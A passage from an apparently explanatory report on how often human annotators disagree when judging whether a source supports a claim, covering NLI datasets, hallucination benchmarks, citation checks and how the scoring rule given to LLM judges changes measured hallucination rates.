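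Implicature is what a speaker suggests without stating it. The papyrus source says that "some of the most authentic" papyrus is sold at one village, which suggests that the rest is sold elsewhere. A reader who accepts the suggestion will say that the source contradicts the claim, but a stricter reader will call the claim unsupported, because "some" doesn't rule out "all". The original annotators split three to two in favor of contradiction.

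The most common cause of disagreement is an inference that is likely but not certain. In one example, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Asked whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 of 100 annotators said yes and 35 said that the text doesn't settle it. All 98 may think the probability is about the same, say 80%, and differ only on whether that is enough for a yes. Jiang and de Marneffe contrast this with the pair about restricting a product's release, where the answer depends on which point in time the reader has in mind. The shares of labels can look alike in the two cases, even though people share an uncertainty in the first and interpret the text differently in the second. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider would help distinguish them, since people who share an uncertainty should all put it in about the same place.

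A possible cause of disagreement doesn't always produce it. In about a quarter of the pairs with a small added detail, at least 80 of 100 annotators chose the same label. In one pair, 97 accepted the added words "said the report", although the source mentions no report. In another, only 7 accepted that windsurfing equipment is for hire "all year round", when the source doesn't mention seasons. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that accepting details like the report matters when programs check generated summaries, because the check should catch an invented report.

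The boundaries between the taxonomy's categories are also not always clear. One person developed the taxonomy, and when a second linguist applied it to 110 pairs, their agreement was 0.69 on a measure similar to kappa.

### Do both sentences describe the same event?

Reference determinacy is the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, as in the example of the two sinking boats. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption can affect a label. In one SNLI pair, the source has a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the claim is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators marked this as a contradiction, but that label depends on the dataset's convention that both sentences describe the same place and moment. Without that convention, the sentences describe two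 unrelated scenes, and the natural label is neutral.

The convention is sensible for captions, but it fails when a program checks a claim against whatever a search returns. Chen and colleagues paired claims from fact-checking datasets with sentences from Wikipedia pages other than the one known to be relevant. They then labeled a sample of 1,143 pairs that an NLI model had labeled supported or contradicted. Only 103 were really supported or contradicted, and in 905 the sentence had no bearing on the claim. For instance, the model judged that a sentence about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place contradicted the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal. These counts show what happens when a model learns from labels that assume both sentences describe the same event, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary fact-checking, because Chen and colleagues were looking for the model's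 mistakes.

In the remaining 135 pairs, the answer depended on whom or what the sentence referred to. One claim dates Sabbir Khan's debut as a director to 2001, while the retrieved sentence says that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the sentence contradicts the claim. Chen and colleagues gave such pairs a fourth label, "ambiguous". Three of them independently labeled a subset with this option included and reached a kappa of 0.83, so they largely agreed on which cases were unclear. Outside annotators might agree less, since these three had also designed the labels.

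ChaosNLI did not tell its annotators whether to assume that the two sentences in a pair describe the same event. Chen and colleagues found ambiguous references in about 46% of the MNLI pairs they sampled from ChaosNLI, while Jiang and de Marneffe attributed disagreement to this problem in 75 of their 450 MNLI pairs, or 17%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often ambiguous references cause disagreement, since a reference can be ambiguous without causing any.

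### Carelessness, loose guidelines or real differences

The opposing view is that people disagree because they are careless or because nobody has told them exactly what to do. Researchers have argued about the guidelines for almost as long as the task has existed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 for a tighter definition of entailment that would limit the use of world knowledge and separate strict entailment from implicature. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because the aim is to model the inferences that readers actually make. Most later datasets followed Manning, and that choice causes some of the disagreement in them.

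Tighter guidelines would help. About a fifth of the causes of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe assigned fall in the guidelines class, and a rule such as "accept only what is certain" would also settle the disagreement over Sir James's nod. But the race car example shows that a rule can produce perfect agreement on a label that is wrong for another purpose.

Carelessness is easier to test for. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics or studying it, label 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Annotators could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence. The method builds on *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which collected reasons together with labels because reasons supplied later by someone else may not be the annotator's own. At least a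 month after finishing, the four annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

The annotators originally gave 878 different labels across the 500 pairs, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors by this definition. In one pair, the source puts a newspaper's price for preprints at possibly as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the claim is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the claim as supported, but on second reading all four annotators rejected the explanation for that label.

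Removing the errors only reduced the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.5. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, examines 498 of the pairs, of which 333 had received more than one label. In 216 of those 333, about two-thirds, someone still defended each label when it was rechecked a month or more later. These are again contested pairs, and both errors and defensible disagreements would be rarer on ordinary text.

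Agreement among the four annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed each explanation that its own writer rejected. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of that increase is automatic, because a vote by the other annotators removes minority readings whether or not they are mistakes. Even so, the sentence pairs had an average of 1.28 labels each.

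Error rates also varied by label. When annotators reviewed their own labels, they withdrew 25% of the "contradicted" ones, 20% of the "supported" ones, and only 6% of the neutral ones. The label they withdrew most often, "contradicted", is also the most serious verdict in a test of honesty or accuracy.

The method can't separate slips from changes of mind. On the preprint pair, another annotator had said that 5 or 6 cents contradicts $5. That annotator later rejected the explanation, so the method counts the label as an error, but two colleagues found the explanation perfectly sensible. Some people are also more willing than others to take back what they wrote. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that the chance of a label being withdrawn depended heavily on who had given it and hardly at all on the pair. With only four annotators,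 the 14.7% could easily have been higher or lower.

Chew and colleagues nevertheless think that much of the disagreement is stable. Some annotators regularly accepted each other's explanations more than their general strictness would predict. Annotators were also less likely to withdraw their own labels on ambiguous pairs, whereas carelessness on hard material should have made them withdraw more. That finding is weaker than it looks, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves. They also warn that two people may accept each other's explanations because they had the same training or share a bad habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports a related pattern in the same data, where annotators differ in which labels they tend to favor.

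Some annotators may interpret a sentence in much the same way but label it differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found cases in which annotators chose different labels but gave similar explanations. For example, two people could both write that Sir James's nod probably means agreement, but one could mark the claim supported and the other neutral. Neither has misread anything, but a score based on the labels will count this as a disagreement.

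### Disputed pairs are hard to spot from their form

If certain kinds of sentence caused most disputes, an evaluator could filter them out in advance. Words like "not", "every" and "only" are plausible causes because they change which inferences are valid. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals bark. It does imply that no puppies bark, because "no" reverses the direction of the inference, from the broader category to the narrower one. An inattentive reader could easily get this wrong.

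Choi tested the idea on all 3,113 inference pairs in ChaosNLI, using a program that tags negation, quantifiers and similar structure in each sentence. People disagreed slightly more about claims containing words that reverse or block the usual inference. But sorting claims by this kind of structure explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement between pairs, and a fuller set of 20 features explained 5%. Given one pair from the more disputed half of the data and one from the less disputed half, a classifier using these features would identify the more disputed pair about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

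The true figure may be somewhat higher in ordinary text, because ChaosNLI leaves out the pairs on which everyone agreed, which narrows the range of disagreement to explain. Choi's program also works mainly from word lists, and it sometimes misclassifies "little" in "little children" as a word that affects the logic. But Chew and colleagues also found that other surface features, sentence length and the number of shared words, were almost no help in predicting which labels would depart from the consensus.

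A model given the sentences identifies disputed pairs better, but not accurately enough to replace a panel of annotators. Jiang and de Marneffe trained one after removing some of the borderline cases from the data. In its best run, it found 492 of 771 disputed pairs and wrongly flagged 321 others. The researchers suggest using such a model to decide which pairs need extra annotators.

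## How often do people disagree about whether a source supports a model's claim?

Hallucination tests mostly score summaries of whole articles, answers with citations, and replies to factual questions, rather than pairs of short sentences like those in ChaosNLI. People disagree much more about some of these than others. In one set of meeting summaries, linguists marked about one sentence in six as something that could be judged either supported or unsupported. Two people who checked short answers against a reference answer disagreed on one in forty.

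### Claims that need outside knowledge

VeriGray, the dataset with the green jacket example, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. Ding and colleagues had annotators label each sentence using a decision tree. The annotators first asked whether the sentence states a fact ("would you like to learn more?" doesn't). If it does, they asked whether the document supports it, either in equivalent words or by inference. An unsupported sentence is "Contradicting" if the document implies it is false, and "Out-Dependent" if the document implies the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge. The remaining unsupported sentences are "Fabricated".

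The formal definitions use D for the document, E for outside knowledge of the world, s for the sentence and ⊨ for "implies":

- Out-Dependent: D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s
- Fabricated: D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and D ∪ E ⊭ s

E doesn't include knowledge of the language, so a reader can rely on what a word means without making the sentence "Out-Dependent". A sentence is "Ambiguous" if it has several readings and the tree gives them different labels, as in the example of the chemical plant relocated "in 2007".

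The definition of Out-Dependent covers more than cases like the green jacket example. It includes any sentence that outside knowledge implies by itself, because that knowledge still implies the sentence when combined with the document. A summary that added "Nicklaus was born in Ohio" would therefore get this label even if the article never mentioned his birthplace. Most readers would probably agree that this is an addition and disagree only about whether to allow it, whereas with the Masters claim they also disagree about what the article conveys.

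Ding and colleagues classed 74% of the sentences as faithful, 15% as unfaithful, 9% as Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% as Ambiguous. The unfaithful share was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences together made up 16% for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the highest share of any model in the dataset. GPT-5 therefore wrote more than twice as many sentences of uncertain status as clearly unfaithful ones, and counting the uncertain sentences as errors would raise its error rate from 6% to 22%.

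These percentages estimate how often readers could reasonably disagree, not how often they did. Two graduate students labeled the sentences and reviewed the results, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed. The students may well have agreed that the Masters claim is Out-Dependent while disagreeing about whether a summary should include it. Ding and colleagues also used five language models to look for labeling mistakes, but only among sentences not already labeled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so the check could move sentences into those two uncertain categories but not out of them.

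### Benign and questionable hallucinations

Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench. Its "benign" label (for additions that world knowledge supports) and "questionable" label were an earlier attempt to deal with the same problem. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version with 660 summaries, and Tamber and colleagues later used 750.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect phrases in the summaries. Each summary received the worst label any annotator gave to a phrase in it. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.75 for the clear categories, "consistent" and "unwanted". It was 0.68 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third class. They give no separate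 figures for "benign" and "questionable", but describe agreement on both as low.

Even these figures probably overstate how much the annotators agreed independently. When they first worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences, and were encouraged to keep their judgments if they were confident, and agreement rose considerably. Some of the increase must come from people noticing errors they had missed, which Bao and colleagues say happens even to experienced annotators. The rest may come from one person persuading another, and the alpha values don't show how much each contributed.

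Two cases show why the new labels didn't resolve the disagreement. One article says that the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and a summary dates the shortlist to 2014. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this, but Ding and colleagues relabeled it Out-Dependent because the article doesn't give the year of the 46th prize. Another article mentions an explosion at a chemical plant in July 2013, and a summary calls it the last explosion. Two of three annotators labeled this "questionable". Ding and colleagues also labeled it Out-Dependent, because a reader would need other sources to know whether the plant had exploded again.

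FaithBench is a poor guide to how common such cases are, because Bao and colleagues kept only articles for which five automated detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They also removed some material that would have caused disagreement. In a pilot, many passages required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked, so the researchers dropped passages with this problem.

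Hallucination rates within this sample still depend heavily on which labels are counted. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% of summaries contain an unwanted hallucination. The figure rises to 62% when questionable ones are included, and to 84% when benign ones are added as well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures are 44%, 54% and 62%, so the gap between the models grows from 5 percentage points to more than 20. Claude seems to add more material that a knowledgeable reader would accept.

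Claude 3.5 Sonnet has high rates here but only 3% unfaithful sentences in VeriGray, which reuses FaithBench's summaries. The unit of measurement explains part of the difference, since one bad phrase is enough to fail a whole summary. But VeriGray's summaries average five sentences, so if Claude's are typical, a 3% error rate per sentence can affect at most about 15% of its summaries, far below 49%. The remaining difference must come from the labels or the choice of documents. Ding and colleagues dropped documents that were very short or contradicted themselves, and some FaithBench passages were designed to trick models into hallucinating.

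### Ambiguity in meeting summaries

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, asked professional linguists to look for ambiguity directly. A summary sentence counts as ambiguous if, given the document, it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite verdicts on whether it is faithful. In the final data, 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries (17%) are labeled ambiguous.

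The taxonomy has 16 types, most of them in three groups. "Implicit reasoning" (29% of the ambiguous sentences) covers inferences that a reader can't trace directly to the document. "Meaning" (29%) covers vague words, phrases that can be read two ways, and paraphrases that change the meaning. "Context" (34%) covers accurate statements that are taken out of their original context or mixed with other content.

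Koupaee and colleagues give an example of a news summary that can be read in two ways. It says that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump had commented on Brexit. In another example, an article says that parents rescued a boy from a pit, and the summary says that they "jumped in". This is a natural way to picture the rescue, but the parents could have pulled him out from the edge.

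The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. Kappa was about 0.40 for their original labels and reached 0.73 only after two experts reviewed both annotators' responses and made a final decision on each sentence. The lower figure better measures independent agreement. If each linguist marked 17% of the sentences as ambiguous, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that for every sentence they both marked, there were about two that only one of them marked.

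The instructions may have contributed to this. For many of the types, a linguist had to decide whether the problem made the sentence noticeably harder to check against the document, which involves guessing how much trouble another reader would have. The ambiguity labels still have some use. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, automated judges agreed better with the human faithfulness labels in every setup they compared.

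It is fairer to compare Koupaee and colleagues' 17% with the roughly 10% of VeriGray sentences in the two uncertain categories together than with the under 1% labeled Ambiguous. Ding and colleagues use "Ambiguous" in VeriGray only when a text has several readings. They would usually label an inference based on common sense Out-Dependent, and a deduction from the document alone faithful. Koupaee and colleagues can count either as ambiguous.

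### Whether a citation supports a sentence

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found plenty of disagreement about whether sources supported models' claims, even though the models had cited specific passages. They examined answers from 45 entries to a competition for systems that search for documents and write answers with citations. Judges read each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support.

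People who labeled claim-source pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels chose the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs. They chose "no support" for 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. On a different set of topics, where people saw GPT-4o's label first, the match was 72%. The change in topics may explain part of the difference, but seeing GPT-4o's label probably made people more likely to accept it.

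Another person then reassessed 537 pairs. Kappa was 0.27 between this person and GPT-4o, and 0.07, barely better than chance, between this person and the original human judges. Thakur and colleagues wanted to understand why people and GPT-4o disagreed, so they may have drawn the pairs mainly from those disagreements. If so, agreement on typical pairs would be higher.

Some disagreements look like ordinary errors. One answer was that Taylor Swift became less naive about relationships as she matured, and the cited article quotes someone saying that "now she's way less naive". The human judge chose "no support", although the guidelines reserve that label for completely irrelevant passages. GPT-4o chose "partial support", which seems right.

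Results are similar for long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with an automated judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. Excluding one system's claims, many of which were hard to interpret, raised agreement to 75%. When the researcher and the judge disagreed, the researcher was stricter 85% of the time. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Two annotators in that study had agreed on 43 of 49 claims in a trial of the instructions.

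Agreement about citations can be high, however. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), three annotators sorted citation failures into fixed categories, with 200 examples for each of five questions. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was at least 0.81.

### Short answers with a reference

People agree most closely when they compare a short answer with a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), two annotators checked 400 answers from five datasets of mathematics, reading comprehension and factual questions, and agreed on 390 (kappa = 0.95). An automated grader had a kappa of 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other.

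Six of the ten disagreements were on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. Kappa on that set was 0.85. On SimpleQA, the annotators agreed on all 80 answers. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that ambiguous reference answers caused the disagreements on HotpotQA. They ran the annotation themselves, so the annotators may have shared a standard that outsiders would have had to learn.

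*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agreement on a much larger scale. One of its two Arabic datasets, HalluScore, contains 14,059 answers from 17 models to 827 questions. Two annotators compared the answers with verified reference answers and supporting evidence, and kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models. In one example, a model was asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and replied "In the year 1945". The year is right, but according to the reference answer he graduated from the University of Damascus. The official label is "hallucinated". Without the reference, an annotator could easily have checked the year and missed the false assumption in the question.

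*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports high agreement on source faithfulness. Five people saw a document, a claim embedded in it and a model's output, and used detailed guidelines to classify how the model had handled the claim. Their majority vote matched an automated judge's verdict of faithful or unfaithful on all 100 outputs. The five people may still have disagreed with one another, since a majority vote hides individual dissent. Knowing which claim to check must also have made the task easier than searching a whole summary for problems.

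### Why agreement varies so much

People have more chances to disagree about a longer text, just as an automated judge has more chances to raise a false flag. If 9% of sentences are Out-Dependent and they occur independently, about 38% of five-sentence summaries will contain at least one. The verdict on the whole summary then depends on how the annotator treats that sentence.

People may also judge long texts by a different rule from the one in their instructions, under which one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule, using four benchmarks with one label per summary. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum, which fails a summary if any sentence fails, or the mean, which gives credit for the sentences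 that pass. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

Some of this could reflect errors by the models, because a single false flag changes the minimum completely but the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues had a person check a sample of sentences and found the models accurate enough for the comparison. They also reviewed summaries that people had passed but that contained a sentence all five models had flagged. Depending on the benchmark, between 50% and 89% of those sentences were unsupported. The samples were small (10 to 28 sentences per benchmark), but they suggest that annotators sometimes pass a summary because most of it is right. If one annotator does this and another applies the strict rule, they will disagree about the summary even if they agree about every sentence in it.

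Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In HalluTruthQA, the other dataset that Alansari and colleagues use, annotators judged every factual claim in a response, including dates, quotations and supporting details. Kappa was still 0.92 for whether the response contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type.

A verified reference answer removes much of the uncertainty about outside knowledge. If the question is how many times Nicklaus won the Masters and the reference answer is "six", an annotator doesn't need to know that the green jacket goes to the Masters winner, or decide whether to use that knowledge.

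Explicit rules can also settle cases that would otherwise divide annotators. Under the HalluScore guidelines, a false claim that the model presents as fact is a hallucination, but a wrong answer that it gives with hesitation is only an error. Annotators who object to that distinction could still apply it consistently.

The choice of items raises some disagreement rates and lowers others. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automated detectors disagreed, which probably made human disagreement more likely too. HalluScore kept questions that often caused models to hallucinate and filtered out unclear ones, so a question could be hard for most models to answer but still easy to grade.

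Chauhan and colleagues chose equal numbers of answers that the grader had marked correct and incorrect. An even split gives a higher kappa for the same rate of agreement. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. In a sample with that mix, the same 92.5% agreement between annotators would have given a kappa of about 0.42 instead of 0.85.

The table gives agreement between people. Where a study reports only the share of uncertain items, the table gives that instead.

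| What people judged | Study | Agreement | How the items were selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences | Ding and colleagues | Not reported; about 10% Out-Dependent or Ambiguous | FaithBench documents, without very short or self-contradictory ones |
| Whole summaries, three classes | Bao and colleagues | Alpha 0.58, probably after discussion | Articles whose summaries divided automated detectors |
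| Whether a summary sentence is ambiguous | Koupaee and colleagues | Kappa 0.40 before expert review, 0.73 after | Existing set of meeting summaries |
| Whether a passage supports a sentence | Thakur and colleagues | Kappa 0.07 | Random sample for a study of disagreements |
| Claims in search answers | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 88% raw agreement | 49 claims in a trial of the instructions |
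| Types of citation failure | *Verified Misguidance* | Alpha at least 0.81 | Stratified samples of 200 |
| Full responses, HalluTruthQA | Alansari and colleagues | Kappa 0.92 | 1,000 questions from each of four subjects |
| Answers, HalluScore | Alansari and colleagues | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98 | Clear questions that often cause hallucinations |
| Short answers | Chauhan and colleagues | Kappa 0.95 | Half graded correct, half incorrect |

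A reasonable working estimate is that people disagree about roughly 10% to 17% of sentences in tests that check free text against a document, such as Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding. For SimpleQA and similar tests with short, verified answers, 2% or 3% is more plausible. The rate for citation checks could be near either estimate, depending on how precisely the instructions define support. Tests of whether a model describes its own work honestly resemble summary tests more than short-answer tests, since the judge compares free text with a long record and has no reference answer. None of these studies measured human agreement on that task.

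## What happens when an unsupported claim is scored as a false one?

People agree most closely when they judge short answers against a verified reference. Automated judges can still misjudge those answers, because "hallucination" can mean either a claim that the reference doesn't support or a claim that is false. When Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to apply the first meaning, it flagged 297 of 300 answers from one small model. Their main human annotator applied the second meaning and flagged 153 of the same answers.

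### Two rules for one label

Valjakka and colleagues write both rules as formulas. Let R be the reference answer, a the model's answer and c a claim made in a, with ⊨ again standing for "implies":

- Source faithfulness flags a if, for some c, R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness flags a if, for some c, either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false.

A specific claim contains a name, date, number or other detail that someone could check. Suppose the question is how many times Jack Nicklaus won the Masters, and the reference answer is "six".

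| Answer | Source faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Six" | Passes | Passes |
| "Six, the last in 1986" | Flags | Passes |
| "Six, the last in 1990" | Flags | Flags |
| "Five" | Flags | Flags |

The rules differ only on the second answer, which is correct and adds something true. Ding and colleagues would call the addition Out-Dependent, and people disagree about whether to allow such additions even when they can see the whole source.

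The formulas also predict the direction of the errors. If the reference is accurate, it can't support a claim that is false or that it contradicts, so any answer that fails on factual correctness also fails on source faithfulness. A perfect judge of source faithfulness, graded against labels for factual correctness, would therefore produce false flags but no misses.

Other benchmarks define hallucination differently. Under the guidelines in *HalluScore* (2026), annotators label a correct answer "no hallucination" even if it includes an inaccurate detail, which they mark separately, so "Six, the last in 1990" would pass. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that an answer isn't a hallucination if it matches the model's training data but has since become false. Both formulas above would flag such an answer.

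### Nine hundred answers

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three datasets: HotpotQA, TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. The main annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness and judged that 401 were hallucinated and 499 were not. A second annotator also labeled 300 of the answers and agreed closely with the first (kappa = 0.808).

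The researchers then compared these labels with those from several automated methods. The simplest was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It penalizes long answers. One model named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then described the book's plot and reception. The answer is correct, but it has 69 words and the reference has five, so its ROUGE-L score is below 0.15. Earlier studies of hallucination detectors counted answers as wrong if they scored below 0.3 or 0.5.

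The cut-offs that best matched the human labels here were far lower, between 0.03 and 0.07. Even with these cut-offs, ROUGE-L missed almost half of the hallucinated answers, since a wrong answer can easily repeat words from the reference. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, did no better overall, with a kappa between 0.32 and 0.49 depending on which model wrote the answers.

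Almost all of the NLI model's errors were false flags, as the formulas predict. At the strict cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 863 of the 900 answers, including 94% of the sound ones, and false flags made up 98.3% to 99.4% of its errors. Kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053, barely better than chance. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 helped, but kappa didn't exceed 0.40.

This result probably has another cause besides true additions. The NLI model received the reference as the source and the answer as the claim, apparently without the question. The word "Melbourne" alone doesn't imply that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, so the model could reject a correct full-sentence answer even if the answer contained no extra information.

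### Changing the prompt

The other seven judges were language models, whose scoring rule Valjakka and colleagues could change by rewriting the prompt. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and it prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt defined it as a contradiction or a false specific detail, and included a warning that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference".

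For each judge and prompt, the table shows false flags as a share of the 499 sound answers and misses as a share of the 401 hallucinated ones.

| Judge | False flags, faithfulness prompt | False flags, correctness prompt | Misses, faithfulness prompt | Misses, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
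| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 19% | 12% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

The correctness prompt affected the two strongest judges very differently. On Mistral-7B's answers, it raised GPT-5.4's kappa from 0.021 to 0.619, but Claude Opus 4.7's only from 0.693 to 0.706. Claude's judgments had already agreed fairly well with the human labels.

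That doesn't make Claude the better judge under the faithfulness prompt. A judge that followed the prompt literally would reject most true additions, and GPT-5.4 did roughly that. Claude accepted 83% of the sound answers, presumably including many with details that the reference lacked. This suits someone measuring factual correctness, but it would mislead someone who wanted to measure source faithfulness and assumed the judge was doing so. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differ, and they have no human labels for source faithfulness to show which judged it more accurately.

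The correctness prompt also increased misses for all seven judges. A judge that flags nearly every answer misses few hallucinations, but separating true additions from false ones requires factual knowledge that the smaller models may lack. Llama-3-8B missed 65% of the hallucinated answers, up from 27%. It had passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so it could apply the rule when the facts were easy.

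### The rule or the length of the prompt

The correctness prompt was also longer and had the judge answer a series of yes-or-no questions, which might have improved the judge's labels regardless of the rule it applied. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a long faithfulness prompt with similar questions and a short correctness prompt without them. They ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers.

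| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Source faithfulness** | kappa 0.41 | kappa 0.31 |
| **Factual correctness** | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.74 |

Changing the rule raised kappa by 0.30 with short prompts and by 0.43 with long ones. Lengthening the correctness prompt raised it only a little, if at all. Lengthening the faithfulness prompt lowered it, perhaps because clearer instructions led the judge to apply the "wrong" rule more consistently. Both correctness prompts also lift the ban on outside knowledge, so the experiment tests both changes together. Separating them would be hard, because a judge can't tell whether an addition is true without outside knowledge.

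### Removing the additions

Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether the additions caused the false flags. They took 140 answers that both annotators had judged sound and used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to cut each one down to its core. The model could only delete words. Human auditors checked whether each shortened version still gave the same answer and rejected two, which left 138. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

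GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers changed from flagged to accepted, and four changed from accepted to flagged. The 45 included the Salinger answer and one that correctly said the Yarra flows through Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

Length may explain part of this drop. Even with the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers, compared with 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. Long answers are harder to judge for several reasons, and deleting the additions also shortens an answer. The 32 answers that GPT-5-mini still flagged need another explanation, although the auditors hadn't checked whether every addition was gone.

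The experiment covered only English questions with short references, and the models that wrote the answers had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems. A length limit cut off more than a quarter of the answers (258), most of them on TruthfulQA. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini still agreed better with the human labels under the correctness prompt on both complete and cut-off answers.

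The comparison also treats one person's labels as correct. The second annotator disagreed with those labels on about 10% of the shared answers. With the correctness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 disagreed with them on 12% and 14% of all 900 answers, so some of the judges' remaining "errors" are probably disputable too. Both annotators accepted an answer that said Greek and Roman artists colored statues with a technique called "flesh-toning". An annotator would have to look up a detail like that, and Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often annotators looked things up.

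### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on legal questions

The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined systems that search a legal text for relevant passages and give them to a language model to write an answer. They used two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) and E5 (which matches meaning), and two legal texts, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They report the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim twice, once counting all unsupported claims as hallucinations and once counting only contradictions.

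With E5 on the GDPR, 20.1% of GPT-4's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 36.2% of GPT-5's. Counting only contradictions reverses the order, with 11.4% for GPT-4 and 5.3% for GPT-5. The table gives all eight comparisons between the two models. The benchmark has 317 questions generated by a model and checked by an expert, plus 142 written by a legal expert.

| Questions | Search | Any unsupported claim: GPT-4 / GPT-5 | Contradictions only: GPT-4 / GPT-5 |
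|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, GDPR | BM25 | 30.9% / 20.1% | 14.7% / 10.7% |
| Benchmark, GDPR | E5 | 20.1% / 36.2% | 11.4% / 5.3% |
| Benchmark, civil code | BM25 | 15.5% / 8.3% | 20.8% / 16.6% |
| Benchmark, civil code | E5 | 9.5% / 22.0% | 14.8% / 20.8% |
| Expert, GDPR | BM25 | 18.3% / 22.5% | 19.7% / 12.7% |
| Expert, GDPR | E5 | 4.2% / 18.3% | 18.3% / 12.7% |
| Expert, civil code | BM25 | 9.9% / 33.8% | 23.9% / 19.7% |
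| Expert, civil code | E5 | 8.5% / 25.4% | 23.9% / 23.9% |

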